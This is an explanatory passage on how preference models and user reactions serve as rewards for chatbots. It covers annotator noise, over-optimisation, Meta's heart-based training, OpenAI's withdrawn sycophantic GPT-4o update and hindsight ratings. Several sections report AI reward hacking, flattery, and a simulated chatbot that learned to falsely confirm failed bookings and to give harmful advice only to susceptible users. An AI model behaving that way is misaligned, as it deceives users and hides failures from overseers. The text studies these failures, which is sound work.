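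To remedy this, they asked five people how much they would pay to replace one response with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. This took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than asking for a choice. A model trained on the stated amounts predicted new ones with 56 per cent less squared error than a model trained on choices. The comparison favours the first model because it was trained on the quantity being tested, but it still suggests that Bradley–Terry rewards are a poor guide to the strength of people's preferences.

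The same problem affects the Cambridge reward, which treats a success as worth 20 turns. The size of a Bradley–Terry reward depends on how consistently people choose, so their choices alone don't determine how many points to subtract for each turn. People could compare whole calls and take length into account, but then they would be deciding for themselves how many turns a success is worth.

The first obstacle for a live service is getting a second outcome to compare. Su and colleagues accept that people judge better in relative terms, but consider ranking pairs of dialogues impractical for real applications. A caller would have to make the same enquiry twice, and would know more the second time. An agent that books a table can't make two bookings for the user to choose between. A chatbot can easily show two replies, but users then have to read both, which Pan and colleagues give as a reason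 for using single ratings.

Showing users a second outcome could remind them of a need they overlooked when rating only one. If the caller who chose Cote also saw a version of the call that included the address, they might remember that they needed it.

Developers often hire annotators to make the comparisons instead, but like auditors, annotators don't know what the user wanted. This hardly matters for a backflip, because annotators can judge one from a written description and a video. Annotators also miss some kinds of failure. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that refusals strongly affected people's overall scores for responses, while factual errors and inconsistencies affected them much less.

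### When people want different things

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything, such as a user's hidden goal, that affects people's choices but isn't part of the preference model's input. They prove that if each pair of outcomes is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks outcomes by their average win rate against the others, a rule voting theorists call the *Borda count*.

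Suppose a restaurant system can give three replies. Reply A has only the phone number, B adds the address, and C also adds a long description. Fifty-five per cent of callers want just the number and rank the replies A, B, C. The other 45 per cent also need the address and rank them B, C, A. Callers therefore choose A over B 55 per cent of the time, A over C 55 per cent of the time, and B over C every time.

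| Reply | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: phone number | 55% | 0 |
| B: phone number and address | 72.5% | 0.53 |
| C: phone number, address and description | 22.5% | −0.99 |

B gets the highest reward, although most people prefer A to B. The fitted model predicts that 63 per cent of people would choose B over A, but only 45 per cent do. More data wouldn't help, because no single set of rewards can match all three percentages.

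B may still do the most good overall, if the first group barely minds hearing an address and the second group badly needs one. But if the first group hates long answers and the second can easily look up the address, A does more good, even though everyone's choices would be the same in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from choices alone. Numerical scores could reveal it if everyone scored honestly and on the same scale. Even asking callers whether they got everything they needed would help here, since 55 per cent would say yes to A and all of them would say yes to B and C, though it couldn't separate B from C.

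The result also depends on which replies are in the data. If nobody had compared anything with C, A would have won. And people can gain by misreporting. If everyone in the first group claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 45 per cent and C's would rise only to 50 per cent, leaving A in first place.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot with mostly well-off users. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Most users gain slightly, but a few lose information they need to afford college.

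Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training a model to predict a range of rewards for each response, so that a wide range indicates disagreement. They tested this on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of choices collected by Anthropic. Some annotators had picked the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, but the data given to the model didn't show which instruction applied. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, an ordinary preference model gave the harmful response a higher reward than the safe one in 25.1 per cent of cases. Scoring each response near the bottom of its predicted range reduced this to 13.4 per cent, with a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness. This scoring suits safety, but it could hurt the callers who need an address, because a reply that only a minority wants also has a wide range of rewards.

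### Errors in recorded choices

Comparisons are more consistent than ratings in most of these studies, but still quite noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68 per cent of the time. The figure was 74 per cent when they had first called one response much better, and 59 per cent when they had called it slightly better. If errors were random and independent, 68 per cent agreement would mean that about 20 per cent of choices were wrong each time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. This rough calculation ignores ties, treats a change of mind as an error, and can't detect a mistake that someone makes both times.

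Agreement between people is in a similar range. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people relabelled existing comparisons without help from AI tools. They matched the original human choice on 81 per cent of the uncontroversial pairs and 76 per cent of the potentially controversial ones.

Some estimates are much higher. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used a program that flags suspicious labels in public datasets. It flagged 39 per cent of labels in HH-RLHF and 48 per cent in SHP, but only 3.6 per cent in HelpSteer, whose annotators rate single responses. The two high figures are probably inflated, because the program assesses each response separately and can flag a correct label when a good response lost to a better one.

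Random errors affect a preference model much as they affect ratings. If random errors reverse a share ε of choices, Youden's index (*J*) is 1 − 2ε. With ε = 0.2, people who would choose A 95 per cent of the time appear to do so only 77 per cent of the time, and the fitted difference in reward shrinks from 2.9 to 1.2. The outcomes keep their order if every pair has the same error rate. Large differences shrink proportionally more than small ones, which makes it even harder to tell important improvements from minor ones.

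*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a correction for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model:

corrected loss = ((1 − ε) × loss for the recorded choice − ε × loss for the reverse choice) / (1 − 2ε)

This is the backward correction again, applied to the loss instead of the reward. The guide suggests that values of ε from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real data. The correction fails at ε = 0.5, where *J* is zero.

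It also assumes that errors are random. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) examined human comparisons of a simulated robot hand handling a pen, and found that 60 per cent of the choices in one dataset and 55 per cent in another contradicted the task's true reward. The researchers describe this as noise, but random guesses would be wrong only half the time, so the annotators may have been judging something else, such as how natural the movement looked.

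Pan, Yang and colleagues' own method, SelectiveRM, doesn't need an error rate. It leaves out a fixed share of the training data, choosing the examples whose labels agree least with those of similar responses. That should remove many careless answers, but, as with CleanRM, an unusual goal can look like an error.

### When the reward rises and quality falls

A preference model can predict most choices correctly and still be a poor target for training. *Over-optimisation* occurs when the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible responses.

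| Response | How often the model gives it | True quality | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad, but with a feature the reward model overvalues | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The learned reward is correct for the two common responses, so it looks useful on ordinary data. Suppose the system generates *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, a method called *best-of-n*.

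| Responses generated | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

With four responses, the system mostly avoids the fair one and rarely finds the bad one. With a hundred, it nearly always finds the bad one and keeps it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern using a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. They trained other reward models on its choices, optimised against those models, and scored the results with the original. The gold-standard score first rose and then fell, with both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a similar curve fits methods like DPO, so the problem persists even without a separate reward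 model.

More comparisons delay the decline, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the achievable true gain that grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* measures how far the policy has moved from the original model, the quantity that a KL penalty restrains. Moving further helps only until *K* reaches about log *M*. Beyond that point, the policy is choosing among responses that the comparisons can't tell apart. If the gain followed this formula exactly, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about a quarter.

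They tested the formula with up to 300,000 choices made by a large reward model. It closely matched the best true reward that smaller models reached, although a formula without the square root fitted the smallest model about equally well. The pattern persisted when 33.6 per cent of the choices differed from the error-free ones. These errors were relatively mild, because they were generated with the Bradley–Terry formula, which mostly reverses choices between responses of similar quality. The experiment therefore doesn't show that preference models can tolerate a third of choices being wrong for a shared reason.

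The kind of error matters here too. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that true quality can also improve steadily or fall from the start. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a severe case in a model trained on legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. By the end of training, answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon, and accuracy was 43 percentage points below its starting level.

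Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes can help, as it did in Pong. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, retraining the reward model on new feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last. The survey also describes reward models that reason in writing before they judge. On existing data, these did better than models that gave only a verdict, but their advantage shrank and often reversed once a policy trained against them. Accuracy on recorded choices is therefore a weak guide to which reward model will train the better policy.

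## User reactions as rewards in deployed chatbots

A company that runs a chatbot can seldom compare two outcomes of the same conversation, but it sees millions of user reactions to single replies. Users click thumbs or hearts, rephrase a question after a bad answer, or carry on with the conversation. Unlike hired annotators, they know what they wanted. Companies that train on these reactions usually get more favorable ones, but it is harder to find out whether more users also get what they came for.

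### How a reaction becomes a reward

Thumbs and emoji reactions are explicit feedback. *Implicit feedback* is what a company can infer from users' behaviour, such as copying an answer, asking for a new one or coming back the next day. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI characters that people chat with on Meta's Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers tried to predict five signals: a love reaction, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a written comment, and whether the user sent another message within ten minutes.

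Continued use can mean opposite things in different products. The Cambridge reward subtracted a point for every turn because callers only wanted a phone number, whereas a reward for continuing gives credit for every extra turn. That may suit someone chatting with a fictional character for fun, but on a general chatbot the next message could just as well be a complaint.

The lack of a reaction is also ambiguous. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a satisfied user may still not copy a reply, and that some kinds of reply draw more reactions than others. Suppose 2 per cent of users who enjoy a joke press the heart, but only 0.1 per cent of those who get a correct answer about tax do. A joke that pleases one user in ten then gets twice as many hearts per reply as a tax answer that helps everyone.

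### Training on hearts

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe the whole process for Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot. They chose the Love reaction, a heart that users can attach to a reply, partly because it correlated with continued use. Users whose share of hearts on their first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5 per cent higher odds. These are correlations, so they don't establish that the replies caused people to stay.

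Only about 0.1 per cent of replies get a heart, so the researchers built a training set of a million replies in which 10 per cent had one. They trained a small Llama model to predict whether a reply got a heart from up to ten turns of conversation, using the same kind of loss as for a preference model. Because hearts were overrepresented in the training data, the predicted probabilities are far too high, but they can still be used to rank replies.

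The researchers then combined this predictor with two preference models trained on experts' choices, one for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and one for safety (weight 0.3). The chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt and trained on the best, with a KL penalty. The researchers trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts, and randomly assigned users to them.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
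|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts received | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version's gain is large enough to be convincing, though it amounts to only 280 extra hearts per million prompts. The moderate version's gain is less certain, because its confidence interval runs from about 1 to 19 per cent and the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user can send many.

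Replies changed mostly in tone, becoming more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual company. The aggressive version also started saying goodbye for no reason, sometimes turn after turn. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking. The mistake was to treat a heart as a sign that the reply was good. Users often give one as they leave, and in the training data messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The predictor was accurate about hearts themselves, since across ten earlier models not trained on hearts, its average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the hearts users actually gave.

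Both versions trained on hearts also ended about half as many replies with a question such as how else they could help. That question might have reminded the caller who chose Cote to ask for the address.

The predictor also penalised justified refusals, because users rarely give a heart to a refusal. Filtering such cases out of the data helped very little, so the researchers relied on the safety reward instead. For the goodbyes, they suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, but they didn't test this.

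### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as *sycophancy*. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of the episode, reports that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

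OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and its early assessment was that each change may have contributed to the problem when combined. The company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable replies and "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI didn't publish a test that removed only the thumbs reward, so nobody outside the company can say how much that reward contributed. Meta's experiment is better evidence of how rewarding user reactions affects a model, since only the weight on hearts differed between its versions.

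OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good before the launch, and so did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the users' response. The release reached everyone on Friday 25 April. The problem was clear by Sunday, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

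Unsurprisingly, the A/B test missed the problem. OpenAI describes these tests as measuring thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If people tend to press thumbs-up when a chatbot agrees with them, agreement raises both the reward in training and the score in the test. Later reporting suggests that tracking users' behaviour for longer wouldn't have helped much. Four employees cited in Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* said that users preferred the candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. According to The Decoder, the team responsible for the model's tone had warned against HH.

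Some users liked GPT-4o's agreeable manner and wanted to keep it. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a revolt among people who found its successor cold. They were about 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people. A thumbs-up was probably accurate if the user wanted warm company, but probably a false positive if they wanted to know whether a business plan was sound and liked being told that it was. The button records both in the same way.

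### Limits on optimisation at Meta

Meta's chat characters are a simpler case, because the company openly trains them for engagement. Nie and colleagues measured *breadth*, roughly how regularly people used the characters, and *depth*, how much the people who used them did so. The main reward was a preference model trained on annotators' choices between replies. Of the eight versions released after the public launch, seven improved on the model they replaced, with gains of up to 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth.

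Version 12 was the exception. Before each release, the researchers computed a *win rate*, the share of prompts on which the reward model scored the new version's reply higher than the old one's. Version 12's win rate was 70.7 per cent on prompts from user traffic, above the 50 to 65 per cent of successful versions, but only 43.7 per cent on prompts from internal traffic. In the live test, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9 per cent.

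The researchers concluded that they had over-optimised the model, training it to the point where the reward model was unreliable. They now keep win rates below 65 per cent, preferably near 60, and treat a gap between the two kinds of traffic as a warning. Versions 13 to 15 did better. However, the exact limit is based largely on one failure, and version 12 also used far more emojis than most, which may have put people off by itself.

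These win rates came from preference models, not from predictors of thumbs. Nie and colleagues trained those predictors as well, and found four biases that made them unsuitable as direct rewards:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over questions.
- Users tend to react at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the predictor favours flattery. The researchers connect this with the GPT-4o case.
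- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses such as romantic role-play and making images. The predictor can do well by recognising the kind of conversation, without assessing the reply.
- The predictor pays too much attention to how satisfied the user seemed in earlier turns.

The first two look the most dangerous for training, because a model can make its replies longer or more flattering. The other two depend mostly on what happened before the reply, so they should affect all replies to the same prompt about equally and largely cancel out in comparisons between those replies.

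Meta therefore uses only the predictors for thumbs-up and continuation, and only to help rank candidate replies. A model writes several replies to a real prompt, the scores help to pick the best, and that reply becomes a training example if it is good enough. Each round can only select from replies the model already gives, which limits the optimization pressure on the predictors but doesn't remove it. Han and colleagues also trained on the best of four replies over many rounds, and their model still produced the goodbyes.

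### Watching time as a reward

The most favourable evidence for using reactions directly comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with 400 million daily users. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes the app's recommendation system, whose reward depends mainly on playing time. Because people spend longer on longer videos, the system compares each viewing with the same person's history for videos of similar length. The top quarter of viewings earn +1, a press of the "dislike" button earns −1, and the system ignores the rest.

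The engineers compared this with a reward model that combined several objectives. The table shows changes from the previous system in the main app and in a lighter version.

| | Main app: reward model | Main app: direct signals | Lite: reward model | Lite: direct signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.27% | +0.30% | +0.16% | +0.21% |
| Watch time | +0.54% | +0.61% | +0.50% | +0.17% |
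| Videos viewed | +0.51% | +0.65% | +0.46% | +0.06% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.8% | +4.0% |
| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% | +11.3% | +4.0% |

Direct signals did better on all three viewing measures in the main app, but in the lighter app they did better only on time spent in the app. They did worse on likes and comments in both apps. The engineers explain that each reward improved what it mostly measured. Direct signals were also more practical because they needed no extra model to score videos and covered everyone who watched, whereas the reward-model method could generate and score new recommendations for only 1 per cent of users.

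The report also argues that rewards taken from real behaviour avoid reward hacking. They do avoid one form of it, in which a policy exploits the errors of a learned model, but they can't distinguish watching a video from being glad to have watched it. A person who opens the app to learn how to fix a tap, finds the right video in a minute and leaves has met their goal but reduced the time spent in the app. Someone who wanted ten minutes of entertainment and stayed for an hour has increased it. Watching time may be a reasonable proxy for people whose goal is to be entertained, but none of the measures in the table distinguishes them from people with other goals.

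### What follow-up messages reveal

A user's next message can carry much more information than a button click. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied these messages in two large public collections of chatbot conversations. Positive feedback was rare, and negative feedback took four forms: repeating or rephrasing the request, saying that the reply was wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for something it had left out. In longer conversations, more than half of the later user messages contained feedback.

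Praise was also a questionable reward. Prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, and in one collection many came from users who were trying to get around a model's safety rules and praised it for complying. Their praise may have accurately reflected their goals, but a company wouldn't want to train on it.

Finding the feedback also introduces errors. In conversations where the researchers had labelled every message, GPT-4o-mini found only 36 per cent of the messages that contained feedback, and 39 per cent of the messages it flagged contained none. A newer model would probably do better.

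The researchers then trained two small models in several ways. One method, KTO, makes replies that drew praise more likely and replies that drew complaints less likely. The others used new replies that a stronger model wrote with or without seeing the complaint. The researchers tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of short questions written by people, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests. These are the scores when the training conversations came from WildChat, the collection closer to everyday use.

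| Training | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praise and complaints (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New replies in random conversations | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New replies after complaints, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New replies after complaints, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

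Showing the complaint to the stronger model gave the best results on short questions but poor results on complex requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. Much of the improvement in the last three rows came from imitating a stronger model, as the row for random conversations shows.

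In September 2026, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend responded to this work in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They asked models to revise replies with and without the user's feedback. On real conversations, a large model resolved the user's complaint 89 per cent of the time with the feedback and 70 per cent without it. A small model did so 53 per cent of the time with it and 26 per cent without. They then selected the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a strong language model which revision was better, without showing it the feedback. It chose the revision made with feedback in only 34 per cent of cases for the large model and 54 per cent for the small one, and called some of the others ties.

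This plausibly explains why feedback has looked useless in some tests, and it fits the broader finding that a judge does badly when it doesn't know the user's goal. But the percentages for real conversations are uncertain, because people agreed only weakly with the automatic check of whether a complaint had been resolved. Agreement was high on artificial examples with known errors, where feedback also raised the small model's success rate from 43 to 78 per cent. The study tested revision, not training, so it doesn't overturn the mixed results in the table.

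Don-Yehiya and colleagues first removed feedback that wouldn't apply to everyone who asked the same question, such as when a user requests a pasta recipe and then mentions that it should be vegan. This left only 47.9 per cent of the feedback. Removing the rest is sensible when training one model for all users, but about half of the feedback concerned users' own goals, which no single reward for everyone can capture.

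*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes using follow-up messages without a separate reward model. After a user complains "I said YES or NO only", the program shows the model that complaint and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each word of its first reply. The signal for each word is

log P(word, given the request and the follow-up) − log P(word, given the request alone)

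Words that become less likely in hindsight, such as those in a long explanation, get a negative value, so training discourages them. The method can identify which part of a reply to change, which a thumbs-down can't. It depends on the user noticing the problem and writing about it.

### When the policy changes the verdict

A model trained on users' approval can increase that approval by serving more users' goals or by making users approve when their goals haven't been met. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied the second possibility with simulated users. In one setting, a chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. The chatbot got poor ratings when it admitted the error, and after a few rounds of training it was telling users that the booking had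 gone through.

An example shows why this is systematic error. Suppose that 80 per cent of bookings succeed whatever the chatbot says.

| | Chatbot admits failures | Chatbot hides failures |
|---|---|---|
| Approval after a successful booking | 95% | 95% |
| Approval after a failed booking | 10% | 90% |
| Average approval | 78% | 94% |
| Youden's index (*J*) | 0.85 | 0.05 |

Approval rises by 16 points, but no additional user gets a ticket. Random errors couldn't produce this, because their rates don't depend on what the policy says. The standard correction would overstate success even more if it used error rates measured on the honest chatbot, turning 94 per cent approval into an estimated success rate of (0.94 − 0.10) / 0.85, or about 99 per cent.

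Williams and colleagues also simulated users who differ in how easily a chatbot can win them over. In conversations about personal problems, a small share of these users approved of replies that supported harmful wishes, and the rest approved of sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from what they had written about themselves and gave the harmful replies only to them. Targeting a hired annotator this way is harder because the model usually has no information about the annotator. The targeting is also hard to detect, since a random audit of 500 conversations would include only about ten with susceptible users.

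The usual safeguards worked only partly. Adding safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, barely changed the harmful behaviour but improved scores on standard safety tests, which could falsely reassure a developer. Tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no difference between the harmful models and the originals. Filtering out conversations that another language model judged harmful helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking.

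All the users were simulated, and the researchers call one of their four settings unrealistic. The experiments show what a model can learn in training if some people rate this way, but not how many people do. Evidence from real users has since made it more credible that some do. Users approved of an updated GPT-4o that OpenAI judged too agreeable. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found that users gave above-average approval to conversations with Claude that might distort their beliefs or actions. Neither case shows a deployed chatbot singling out susceptible users.

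### Ratings given after the consequences

If users approve because they expect a good outcome, one remedy is to ask them after they have seen the outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advise shoppers. The chatbot has access to each product's features, and the shopper has to ask about them. In ordinary training, a language model playing the shopper rates the conversation as soon as it ends. In *hindsight* training, it first sees a simulated outcome, such as the television lacking the 8K screen the shopper required.

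The argument for simulating the outcome is that the chatbot can't improve that outcome through persuasion. The simulation doesn't take the conversation as input, so a false claim about the screen raises the shopper's expectations but not the quality of the television. The simulation may contain errors, but the chatbot gains nothing by trying to influence them.

The researchers then tested the two kinds of chatbot with 200 people, each of whom was given a requirement. The participants rated the conversation immediately, then rated it again after learning whether anything they had bought met the requirement.

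| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The benefit score is −1 for buying something that fails the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for meeting it at the lowest price. On average, people would have done better to buy nothing than to follow the first chatbot, yet their immediate ratings of the two chatbots were nearly the same. For the first chatbot, these ratings had no significant relationship with the benefit score. This is the clearest experiment with real people on the difference between winning a user's approval and meeting the user's goal, although language models supplied all the ratings used in training.

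The researchers could measure benefit because they had assigned the requirements, as the Cambridge engineers had assigned their callers' tasks. Anyone running a simulation for real users would have to guess what each user needed.

Waiting for real consequences avoids that guess but brings other difficulties. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first statement about the withdrawn update, attributed the update's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback, and the company planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether people keep using the product, are much harder to predict from individual replies. Return visits also don't show that users were well served, since users reportedly returned more often to the version that OpenAI had to withdraw. A message the next day asking whether everything had worked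 out would be more direct. By then, the caller who chose Cote would know that the address was missing, but they would have to be willing to answer.
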